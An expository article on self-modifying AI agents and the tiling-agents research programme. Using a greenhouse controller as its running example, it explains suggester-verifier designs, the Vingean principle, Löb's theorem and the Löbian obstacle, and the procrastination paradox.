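Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), argues that the difficulty arises because an agent that hands over control has to affirm in advance every verdict its successor might ever reach, whereas accepting advice about one action requires trusting only one verdict. Weaver suggests forbidding the second program to act and using it only as a theorem-proving assistant. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of the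 source code it may rewrite. The greenhouse controller might improve its prover every night but never change the routine that opens the valves.

Weaver's restriction makes the problem easier, but it rules out some of the changes the equal-footing argument was meant to allow. The controller could never become forty processors, because the protected routine would have to stay in charge. The routine would also be its own successor every morning, and someone would still need a reason to trust it.

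### A default that needs no proof

Fallenstein and Soares' own agent seems to bring back a privileged option, a fallback policy that needs no proof. The agent follows this policy unless it receives a different action and a proof that the action does at least as well. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as the initial fallback, because it is "at least unlikely to destroy the world".

The agent still compares both options on a single scale of expected utility, and both values depend on what happens afterwards. However, the agent checks the proposal, whereas the designers judged the fallback before they switched the agent on. If the designers judged badly, a valid proof that the proposal does at least as well as the fallback shows little about whether the proposal is good. In the greenhouse, leaving the valves as they are is harmless on a mild night but kills the seedlings in a heatwave,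 when almost any proposal would do at least as well.

The fallback can also be to carry on as before. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that takes no action as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. The value of the fallback then depends on what this identical agent will do, including which proposals it will accept later, so doing nothing is not a simple standard of comparison. They warn that this makes it very difficult to prove that any proposal does as well as the fallback.

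### Judging a program whose moves are unknown

The controller cannot assess a serious planning program by listing what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if a parent agent could check its successor's choice in every scenario, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. So the agent has to be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict.

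Chess shows that this is possible. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know what moves it would make. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. But the programmers did know that it would try to win. According to *Vingean reflection*, an essay by Yudkowsky, they based this belief on how the program searched through possible continuations of the game. Somebody who watches Deep Blue play a beginner can be almost certain of the result without being able to predict the next move.

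Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concerns an agent that has to decide beforehand, with less computing than its successor will use. Such an agent can have the successor's source code and still be uncertain what the successor will do. The article records the objection that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its calculations on paper. That person could, but would be running Deep Blue by hand, and would know each move only when the calculation had produced it. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a box containing an elaborate contraption that sends a ball to one of two exits. Someone can know exactly which contraption is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out.

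An agent in this position can try to prove a general statement about its successor. Compare these two claims:

- The successor will water tomorrow, and watering will be good.
- For every action $a$, if the successor takes $a$, then $a$ will be good.

To prove the first claim, the controller has to predict the action. The second claim mentions actions only through the quantifier "for every action", so the controller can try to prove it from the successor's code without knowing whether tomorrow will be cloudy. According to Arbital, the successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers in the theory of tiling agents.

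*Vingean Reflection* (2015), a separate report by Fallenstein and Soares, covers this kind of reasoning. MIRI's announcement of it, *New report*, claims that theoretical work should use models that respect the Vingean principle, and that expected utility maximisation does not respect it. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this to the standard theory's assumption that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Such an agent cannot know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing which optimal policy it will follow, so the theory cannot describe an agent that is confident in its successor's competence but does not know what its successor will choose.

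People are often in that position. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city and leaves the details to their later self. The 2015 report studies agents that use formal proofs because proof seemed at the time the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

How abstract the judgement has to be depends on the successor. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing methods of program verification could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running a whole war would be harder to verify, because it has far more freedom and may come up with strategies that nobody expected. Similarly, in the greenhouse, it is fairly easy to verify that a new valve driver never opens two valves at once, but much harder to verify that a program which redesigns the planting every spring will always serve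 the gardener's purposes.

The valve example also shows when unchanged code deserves an exemption. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to inspect and modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, so that we can prove properties of a system whose code keeps changing. If a property concerns only the code, leaving the code alone preserves it, and no new proof is necessary. For example, a driver that could never open two valves at once still can't if its code hasn't changed. But "keeps the plants healthy" is a property of the code and the greenhouse together, and a new camera or a hot summer can destroy it while the code stays the same. The equal-footing argument applies to properties of this second kind, including expected utility.

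### Designs that repeat

An agent design tiles if it approves successors of the same design, which approve further successors of that design, and so on without limit. The name comes from floor tiles, which repeat one pattern over an area of any size. Demski's *seeking collaborators* (2024) gives a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if, whenever predecessor and successor both have them, any self-modification is guaranteed to preserve them.

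Quantilisers show that an attractive design can fail to tile. A quantiliser is an agent designed to avoid pursuing its goal too hard. It starts from a range of actions that its designers trust on the whole, ranks them, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. This limits the damage if the goal is slightly wrong. But Demski and Garrabrant observe that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve this method when it improves itself. If one of the actions in the top 1% is to install a program that always takes the highest-ranked action, the quantiliser may well choose it and so lose its caution.

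Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied tiling in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They concentrated on agents that build successors much like themselves, even though the interest of self-improvement lies in large changes, because they expected most self-modifications to leave most of the agent as it is. They also thought an agent that could make only drastic changes would be odd. Fallenstein and Soares likewise expect most self-modifications to leave most of the agent unchanged. For example, an agent that fixes a rounding error in its rainfall forecast has no reason to replace its goal, planner and standard of proof at the same time.

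In formal logic, a program almost identical to the agent can be the hardest kind for it to approve, though one would expect it to be the easiest. ZFC can prove that PA is consistent but, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Since an unchanged copy is the closest possible copy, whatever stops the agent from approving small changes also stops it from approving no change.

### Four requirements for trust

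Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four things that a satisfactory theory of such agents should provide. The first, which they call indefinitely tiling trust, is that an agent can approve successors that are just as able to approve their own successors. Suppose each version of the greenhouse controller could trust a new version only if the new one reasoned from slightly weaker axioms. The first few updates would go through, but eventually some version would be too weak to approve anything. A controller meant to run for decades needs to be able to approve new versions without this progressive weakening.

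Reflectively coherent quantified belief is the requirement that an agent accept "for every n, φ(n)" if it knows that it would accept φ(n) for each number n. For example, suppose a controller can show that, for each day n, it will be able to prove that its watering plan is safe on day n. It should then conclude that the plan is safe every day.

PA does not have this property. Let φ(n) be the statement "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". If φ(n) is true for a particular n, PA can prove it by checking. If φ(n) is false, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including φ(n). PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that every φ(n) is provable in PA, written ∀n □φ(n). But the general statement ∀n φ(n) means that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent PA cannot prove that.

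With reflective trust, an agent can approve of its own way of reasoning when it considers that reasoning as a design. Suppose the gardener builds a second, identical greenhouse and asks the controller to specify a program for it. If the controller waters based on proofs in T, it should be willing to specify a program that does the same. Otherwise it relies on a rule that it would not choose for an identical greenhouse.

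Naturalistic trust extends this to other reasoners in the agent's environment. Suppose a theorem prover in the greenhouse displays "2 + 2 = 4", and the controller has good reason to think the prover is working correctly. The controller should be able to conclude that 2 + 2 = 4, because the display is evidence that the prover has found a proof, and the existence of a proof is a reason to believe the statement.

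The second step is trivial here, because the controller can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 itself. It matters when the screen displays a theorem that the controller would need a year to prove. To believe that theorem tonight, the controller has to infer "this is true" from "this is provable", which requires the same premise, □φ → φ, that it needed for its successor. Weaver considers a single displayed theorem manageable, since the controller has to accept only one result. But an embedded agent is also a physical device that produces proofs, so its reasons for trusting the box on the shelf should also apply to the program that will be on its own disk tomorrow.

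## How an agent could prove that a rewrite is safe

To trust tomorrow's program because of the proofs that program will find, the controller needs an exact statement of what it has to prove tonight. Fallenstein and Soares derive one by reducing Orseau and Ring's model to a single decision. The agent makes one observation $o$ from a finite set $O$ and takes one action $a$ from a finite set $A$. A function EU gives the expected utility of each observation-action pair as a number between 0 and 1.

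Fallenstein and Soares call this view "myopic" because it focuses on the first choice and uses EU to account for everything after it. Suppose the controller sees a cloudy sky, waters the plants and installs new planning code. EU(cloudy, water and install) covers today's watering, what the new code does tomorrow and what that code's successors do after that.

EU contains nearly all of the agent's model of its environment, including its uncertainty. But the agent has only a definition of EU, in the language of set theory, and never has to calculate its value. A definition can be enough, because comparing two quantities is often easier than calculating either. Suppose two actions have identical effects except that one also saves a litre of water, and saving water always increases utility. The controller can prove that this action has the higher expected utility without predicting how the plants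 will do over the next ten years.

### The suggester and the verifier

The agent's fallback policy, written $\pi_{fb}$, gives a default action for each observation. A second program, the suggester $\sigma$, tries to improve on the default. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe how the parts fit together in three steps:

1. Run the suggester on the observation and the default action. It returns another action and a proof.
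2. If the proof passes the verifier, take the suggester's action.
3. Otherwise, take the default action.

The proof has to establish one particular statement in a fixed theory $T$, such as ZFC:

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

This is the target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares take the term from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has a very similar design.

Kumar and Fallenstein describe the suggester as "sophisticated, untrusted code" and the verifier as simple and trustworthy. The greenhouse's suggester could be the supplier's latest planner, which nobody at the greenhouse understands. The verifier only has to check the proof line by line. Fallenstein and Soares define the suggester as a deterministic algorithm that always returns either an error or an action with a purported proof. A real controller would also need a time limit, since a suggester that ran forever would prevent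 the default action.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) shows some of the precautions this arrangement needs in practice. Its agents rewrite their own code and write proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent reports whether each attempt succeeded, but the scoring ignores this report. Instead, a fixed program checks the proof again together with the statement the agent was supposed to prove. The program rejects proofs containing commands that could substitute an unrelated theorem, and it protects its own files against tampering.

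The greenhouse verifier would need similar protection. A valid proof that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't justify opening the valves, so the verifier must check that the proof's conclusion is the target theorem for the proposed action. In the Lean system, these checks determine which mathematical problems count as solved. Fallenstein and Soares want to apply the same kind of check to rewrites.

### Why the agent does at least as well as its fallback

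Fallenstein and Soares write $\mathrm{sv}_T(EU,\sigma,\pi_{fb})$ for the policy that results from combining these parts. They argue informally that, for every observation,

$$EU\big(o,\ \mathrm{sv}_T(EU,\sigma,\pi_{fb})(o)\big) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

If the agent takes the default action, the two sides are equal. If it takes any other action, the verifier has accepted a proof in $T$ that the action is at least as good as the default. Anyone who believes that the theorems of $T$ are true should therefore believe that the action is at least as good.

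The argument holds regardless of the suggester's motives or competence. If the default is worth 0.60, a skilled suggester might find an action worth 0.95, and a useless one will leave the agent with 0.60. A malicious suggester can pick the worst action that has a valid proof, but even that is worth at least 0.60.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has described the aim of AI safety as a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". In Fallenstein and Soares's agent, a cautious fallback and the verifier make destructive actions unlikely, while any benefit has to come from the suggester.

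### Tomorrow's program in today's calculation

So far, the argument explains why people might build such an agent. The agent itself has to use the same argument to approve a successor. Suppose it has observed $o$ and is considering an action $a$ that will leave it running a new policy $\pi'$. To take this action, it needs a proof of the target theorem, so $T$ has to prove each numbered statement below.

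The value of $a$ depends on what happens next. The agent might make some observation $o'$, with probability $P'(o')$. Alternatively, the boundary between agent and environment might break down, with probability $P'(*)$, so that the picture of a program receiving an observation and choosing an action no longer applies. For example, water might get into the controller's circuits, or the gardener might take the machine apart. Writing $EU'_*$ for the expected utility in that case and $EU'(o',a')$ for the expected utility of taking action $a'$ after observing $o'$, the first condition is

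$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o'\in O} P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'(o')) \tag{1}$$

The action's value is the average value of what follows from it, where $\pi'$ chooses what to do after each observation. Reasoning in $T$ does not require knowing what $\pi'$ will choose, because $\pi'(o')$ can stand for "the output of this source code on this input" even if nobody has run the code.

Fallenstein and Soares are mainly interested in a successor that is also a suggester-verifier agent, with its own theory $T'$, suggester $\sigma'$ and fallback policy $\pi'_{fb}$. The second condition compares the two fallback policies:

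$$P'(*)\cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o'\in O} P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o')) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)) \tag{2}$$

The left side is the value of installing the new program if it then only followed its fallback. This value must be at least that of the old fallback action. To prove this, $T$ needs an upper limit on the value of the old fallback and a lower limit on the value of the new one. A simple fallback with predictable consequences makes the proof much easier.

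Suppose the controller's old fallback is to leave the valves alone, which is worth 0.60. The new program's fallback is a simple watering timer:

| What happens next | Probability | Value with the new fallback | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary breaks down | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Cloudy morning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Clear morning | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.61 |

Condition (2) narrowly holds, since 0.61 is more than 0.60. If the chance of a breakdown were above about 12%, with the remaining probability still split five to four between cloudy and clear mornings, the total would fall below 0.60.

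The controller also has to rule out the possibility that the new program will do worse than its own timer. It needs

$$\forall o'\in O:\ EU'(o',\pi'(o')) \ge EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o')) \tag{3}$$

If $T$ can prove (3), it can also prove the target theorem. The sums in (1) and (2) are identical except that (1) contains the successor's real choices and (2) contains its fallback choices. By (3), each real choice is worth at least as much as the corresponding fallback choice, so $EU(o,a)$ is at least 0.61, which exceeds the required 0.60. The verifier then lets the controller install the new program.

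### From provable to true

Condition (3) is the informal argument again, this time about the successor. People accepted that argument because they believed that the theorems of $T$ are true. The agent needs the corresponding belief about its successor's theory $T'$, as a statement that $T$ can prove. This is the soundness schema, which Fallenstein and Soares assume for every formula $\varphi(n)$ in the language of set theory:

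$$\forall n\in\mathbb{N}:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n) \tag{4}$$

Uniform reflection is the form of the schema in which $\varphi$ is true of a particular number whenever $T'$ proves $\varphi$ of that number. Suppose $\varphi(n)$ means "the watering plan is safe on day $n$". If $T'$ proves that the plan is safe on day 17, the controller can conclude that it is safe on day 17, and likewise for any other day. $T'$ does not have to prove anything about all days at once.

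The next step applies the schema to observations and actions. Since $O$ and $A$ are finite, the agent can number their elements, so a statement about an observation and an action becomes a statement about numbers. For any such statement $\varphi(o',a')$, the schema gives

$$\forall o'\in O,\ a'\in A:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(o',a') \rightarrow \varphi(o',a') \tag{5}$$

The agent chooses $\varphi(o',a')$ to be the successor's own target theorem, $EU'(o',a') \ge EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o'))$. It then examines the successor's source code, from which $T$ can prove that

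$$\forall o'\in O:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(o',\pi'(o'))\ \lor\ \pi'(o') = \pi'_{fb}(o') \tag{6}$$

The symbol ∨ means "or". For each observation, either $T'$ proves that the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback, or the successor takes the fallback action. This follows from the three-step program, because the successor takes another action only if the verifier accepts a proof.

Combining (5) and (6) gives

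$$\forall o'\in O:\ EU'(o',\pi'(o')) \ge EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o')) \tag{7}$$

If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides are equal. If it takes an action with a proof, (5) lets us infer that the proved statement is true. Statement (7) is the same as (3), so the derivation is complete.

Conditions (1) and (2) concern the environment. They require that the action installs the new program and that the new fallback is good enough. Condition (4) concerns only the two theories, and the whole derivation depends on it. A consistent theory cannot meet this condition for itself, so the proof fails if $T$ and $T'$ are the same consistent theory.

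### Why the agent cannot skip the soundness schema

The controller has only two possible observations, so it could run the new code on both and compare the code's actions directly with the timer. It could not do this with a serious planning program.

The controller could instead examine the possible actions. For a harmless action, it might prove directly that the action is at least as good as the timer. For a harmful one, such as draining the tank onto the seedlings, it would have to show that the successor will never find a proof in favour of it. Proving the action harmful is not enough, because a successor with an inconsistent theory could still prove it good. For this reason, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), each agent in a chain of proof-based agents has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent.

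The derivation requires both the successor's verification software and the theory $T'$ to be reliable. Statement (6) requires the verifier to accept only valid proofs, and condition (4) requires valid proofs in $T'$ to have true conclusions. Condition (4) is needed because even a flawless verifier would accept a valid proof of a false statement if the axioms allowed one.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a hypothetical operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. (HOL, or higher-order logic, is a formal logic used by several proof-checking programs.) In a simple design, the system accepts an update if the code that handles replacements is unchanged and the update comes with a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement. The developers have to establish only once that the proof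 checker works and that its logic can be trusted.

A more general design also allows updates to the replacement code. The proof that comes with an update must then show that the whole new version is safe, including any new way of replacing itself. To verify such a system before it runs, the developers must be able to infer that any future update is safe just from the existence of a proof that it is. If later versions are also to allow changes to their replacement code, their developers must repeat this inference, with no limit on the number of times. The greenhouse controller needs to make the same inference whenever it considers a successor that can choose its own successor.

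### What the controller never has to know

In the greenhouse example, the controller approves the new program on the basis of the timer alone. Suppose the next morning is cloudy, and the new suggester finds an action worth 0.9 with a valid proof. If it would do this on every cloudy morning and use the timer on clear ones, the rewrite was really worth

$$0.1\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0.9 + 0.4\times 0.6 = 0.71$$

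The old controller did not need to know this action or the value 0.71. It proved only that the rewrite was worth at least 0.61 and that the new program would do at least as well as its timer, whatever action it took. The model satisfies the Vingean principle because the successor's actions appear in (3) and (7) only as $\pi'(o')$, within a statement about all observations.

On a cloudy morning, the new program can depart from the timer only for something worth at least 0.7, whereas the old controller only had to beat 0.60. Kumar and Fallenstein say an agent of this kind could "ratchet up a minimum utility requirement" in this way. But condition (2) compares averages, so the minimum doesn't have to rise in every case. On a clear morning, the new fallback is worth exactly 0.6, and after a breakdown the value is only 0.2.

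Because the proof doesn't count the value of anything the suggester might find, the controller can also reject good rewrites. If the new timer were worth 0.65 on cloudy mornings instead of 0.7, the total in (2) would be 0.585. The controller could not approve the rewrite with this proof, even though the new program would still find the action worth 0.9 and the rewrite would still be worth 0.71. To approve it, the controller would need a separate proof that the new suggester will succeed often enough.

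### How far the result reaches

The guarantee sets a minimum, but it does not ensure that the agent will ever improve. EU must be defined, but it doesn't have to be computable. It could depend on whether a certain program ever stops, which no general method can determine. $T$ may then be unable to prove that an action beats the default, even if it does. In other cases a proof exists but is too long to find. The agent takes the default in both situations, so a controller that always follows its fallback would still satisfy the guarantee.

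Kumar and Fallenstein found that the proofs are hard to produce even for Botworld, a toy grid world with simple rules in which robots can build, inspect, program and destroy one another. The task was to construct a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe agent of the same architecture. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot survives. The suggester's proof has to include formal definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the logical machinery, and their software took disproportionately longer as the number of definitions grew.

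By 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. They thought a working self-improving agent was possible and would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports Kumar's later assessment that the project was a massive undertaking but had built much of the necessary infrastructure. The estimate predates agents that write their own Lean proofs, like the 2026 ones, so the work might take fewer people now, though someone would still have to define the world and the goal correctly.

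Those definitions matter because the verifier cannot check them against the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that agents based on logical proof must assume a probability distribution over environments. In the greenhouse, the proof uses a 10% chance of a breakdown. If the true chance is 30% and the old fallback is still worth 0.60, the new program with its timer is worth only about 0.52. Even with the action worth 0.9 on cloudy mornings, the new program is worth slightly less than 0.60. The rewrite therefore makes things worse, although every line of the proof is valid. An untrusted suggester adds to this risk because it searches for actions that pass the verifier, and some may pass only because the definition of EU contains a mistake.

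Proofs are also poorly suited to beliefs that change. A valid proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later, but a probability estimate may have to change if the controller discovers a leaking pipe. The controller would then have to revise its definition of EU and look for a new proof. Kumar and Fallenstein list support for reasoning without proofs as an improvement they would like to see. Demski's *Understanding Trust* takes a step towards this with basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

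The derivation covers only some of the successors that the model allows. In (1), $\pi'$ can be any policy, but (6) relies on the successor being another suggester-verifier agent. The new suggester can work in any way, because the derivation doesn't depend on how it finds proposals, and the fallback policy can change as long as (2) holds.

The goal can change much less, because the same function $EU'$ has to appear both in (1), where it measures what the present agent cares about, and in the successor's target theorem. If the supplier's program instead proved theorems about saving water, they might all be true, but they would not establish (3), so the controller could not use them to approve the update.

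The controller would need a different proof to approve a successor with a different design. It could not use (6) for the forty processors, because no verifier would check a proposal before it reached the valves.

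## Two ways trust in a successor fails: the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox

The controller's proof depends on the soundness schema, which lets it infer that whatever its successor's theory proves is true. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, no consistent theory can prove its own soundness schema. The controller therefore can't complete the proof for a successor that uses the controller's own theory, even though the controller already acts on that theory's proofs.

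### Löb's theorem

Let T be PA, ZFC or any other theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem holds for every statement φ:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when it can prove φ. This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless. For example, nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would still agree that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But PA can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture.

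The proof uses three facts about the box:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check the proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because anyone who has proofs of A → B and of A can join them into a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a general method for constructing such sentences, gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Let φ be "it is safe to drain the tank onto the seedlings". L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, it is safe to drain the tank onto the seedlings". Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

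| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | one half of the definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T can check the proof of line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | joining proofs, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | joining proofs again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | the third fact |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | line 8 and the other half of the definition of L |
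| 10 | □L | T can check the proof of line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold in any such theory and show that if L is provable, so is φ. Only line 7 uses trust, to go from "φ is provable" to "φ". Line 8 is then the condition that L expresses, so T has proved L, and φ follows. The argument uses no information about tanks or seedlings.

L resembles the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which careless reasoning proves that Santa Claus exists. L is about provability instead of truth, so it is harmless as long as T does not contain line 7.

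### A parent and successor with the same theory

An engineer can write down a theory that contains its own soundness schema. Fallenstein and Soares note that the diagonal lemma gives such a theory as an extension of ZFC, with T and T′ the same. This theory satisfies condition (4), so the controller's derivation succeeds. But the theory also proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

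Suppose ∀n φ(n) were provable. Then each φ(n) would be provable, and by the schema each would be true. We can formalize this argument in T, so T proves □(∀n φ(n)) → ∀n φ(n). By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves ∀n φ(n), so the controller would come to believe ∀n φ(n), whatever φ is.

Now let φ be the successor's target theorem. T proves that

$$\forall o'\in O,\ a'\in A:\ EU'(o',a') \ge EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o'))$$

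This means every action is at least as good as the new fallback after every observation, so the fallback is the worst possible policy. In the greenhouse, the fallback is the watering timer, and T proves that draining the tank onto the seedlings is at least as good. The verifier will accept this proof because every line is valid. The agent was supposed to do at least as well as its fallback even with a malicious suggester, but a suggester that has learned Löb's argument can now get any action approved.

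A controller with this theory might still work well for years if its suggester never found such a proof. But the suggester's job is to search for proofs in favour of new actions, so a more capable suggester would be more likely to find one.

### A parent that reasons in ZFC

The alternative is to drop the schema and let both programs reason in ZFC. Suppose someone offers the controller a copy of its own code that differs only in correcting a rounding error in the rainfall forecast. As before, the controller can prove that the action installs the new program, that the new fallback is good enough, and that the new program will depart from this fallback only if it has a proof in ZFC.

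The controller still has to infer that an action with such a proof is at least as good as the timer. By Löb's theorem, ZFC can prove this inference for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is at least as good as the timer. So the controller would have to settle each of the successor's possible decisions in advance, or at least prove which ones the successor will make. If it can't, it can't complete the derivation and refuses the correction.

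This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named in 2013. It applies equally to an unchanged successor. A ZFC controller could still approve a successor by working through all its calculations, or approve one that reasons in a weaker theory such as PA. But it cannot approve a successor for the general reason people approved the controller, which is that an agent that acts only on proofs in ZFC will act well.

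### Knowing that a proof exists

The obstacle also affects a machine that never hands over control. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver imagines a machine M that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. If an assistant with the same theory reports a proof of A, M is in the same position as the controller with its theorem prover. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows what the result will be.

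M can have the same trouble without an assistant. The shortest proof of A might be astronomically long, even though a short argument shows that a proof exists. M could write a program to print the proof but never finish running it. M would then know that a proof of A exists and still not be allowed to act.

M's designers can easily remedy both cases by changing its rules so that a proof of □A permits the same action as a proof of A. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the new rule changes what M may do without changing its theory. But Weaver describes two further cases that this remedy does not cover.

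One is the gap between ∀n □A(n), "every instance is provable", and the general statement ∀n A(n). PA's own consistency is one example, and Goodstein sequences are another. To construct a Goodstein sequence, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. If we start from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we start from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence keeps growing for an enormous time but eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps with more than 120 million digits.

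Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. He assigned each term an ordinal, a kind of number that can be infinite, by replacing the base with the first infinite ordinal. Changing the base doesn't change this ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. PA can reproduce the argument for any particular starting number, and can prove that it has a proof for each one. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the general theorem.

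Suppose the greenhouse controller reasons in PA, and someone offers it a program that asks the gardener for a number, runs the Goodstein sequence from that number, and opens the valve when it reaches 0. For each particular number, the controller can prove that the valve will open. It can also prove that it has such a proof for every number. But it cannot prove the general statement that the valve will open for every number.

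A controller that reasons in ZFC can prove Goodstein's theorem, but it has the same kind of gap elsewhere. Weaver proves that such a gap exists in every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. As with PA, the example is the theory's own consistency.

Weaver had raised a similar puzzle about human reasoners in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, which concerns predicativism, a restrictive view of which infinite sets mathematicians may define. Some logicians claim to have found the exact limit of what a predicativist can prove, and they give a recipe that produces an acceptable proof of each statement below it. But if we can see that the predicativist would accept every one of these proofs, it is unclear why the predicativist can't see this too, accept all the statements at once and so go past the limit. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs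 that would block this step. A machine that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory, however, clearly can't take it.

The other case the remedy leaves open is a proof that A is either true or provable (A ∨ □A). Either alternative should permit the action, but M cannot tell which holds, so it has neither of the proofs its rules require. This matters for rewrites because statement (6) in the controller's derivation has the same form. After each observation, the successor's action either has a proof in its favour or is the fallback action, which is as good as itself.

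M's designers might try to cover every such case with one rule, on which an action is acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. Let ψ be the statement that a given action is acceptable. By the rule, □ψ → ψ holds immediately, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of ψ. Every action is therefore acceptable, including draining the tank. This happens even if T is consistent. (Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb found his theorem in answering that it is.)

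Another idea is for M's designers to delete the provability claims and let M act on what remains. Weaver shows that this fails too. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the words "PA proves", this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### A button that can wait

In all these cases, the machine seems too cautious, but letting it trust proofs that it has not seen can also go wrong, as the procrastination paradox shows. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

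The agent considers doing nothing for now. At the next step, it will either press the button or leave it, and it will leave it only if it has found a good argument that some later version will press it. Either way, the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting does no harm. It waits, repeats the same reasoning at every later step, and never presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares named the paradox after people who are always planning to do their work later. A human procrastinator usually knows that something is wrong, but this agent has what looks like a proof that the work will get done.

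Their formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent. There is one possible observation, ô, and two actions, 1 for pressing the button and 0 for waiting. The fallback policy is to press. The expected utilities are

$$EU(\hat{o},1) := 1, \qquad EU(\hat{o},0) := EU\big(\hat{o},\ \mathrm{sv}_T(EU,\sigma,\pi_{fb})(\hat{o})\big)$$

Pressing the button achieves the goal completely. Waiting is worth whatever the same agent's choice at the next step is worth. The conditions for approving a rewrite then hold as follows:

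| Condition | In the button problem |
|---|---|
| (1) The action's value is the average value of what follows | true by the definition of EU(ô, 0) |
| (2) The new fallback is at least as good as the old one | 1 ≥ 1, since both fallbacks press the button |
| (4) What the successor's theory proves is true | assumed, with T and T′ the same |

The derivation succeeds, so T proves that EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1), which is the target theorem for waiting. The suggester offers it, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. The same proof is available at every later step.

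If the agent always waits, the definition of EU(ô, 0) reduces to EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which any value satisfies. EU(ô, 0) is supposed to measure whether anyone ever presses the button, so its value should be 0, and the theorem that it is at least 1 is false. The fallback policy was the best available, and the agent abandoned it because of a proof that waiting was just as good.

### Different theories, the same delay

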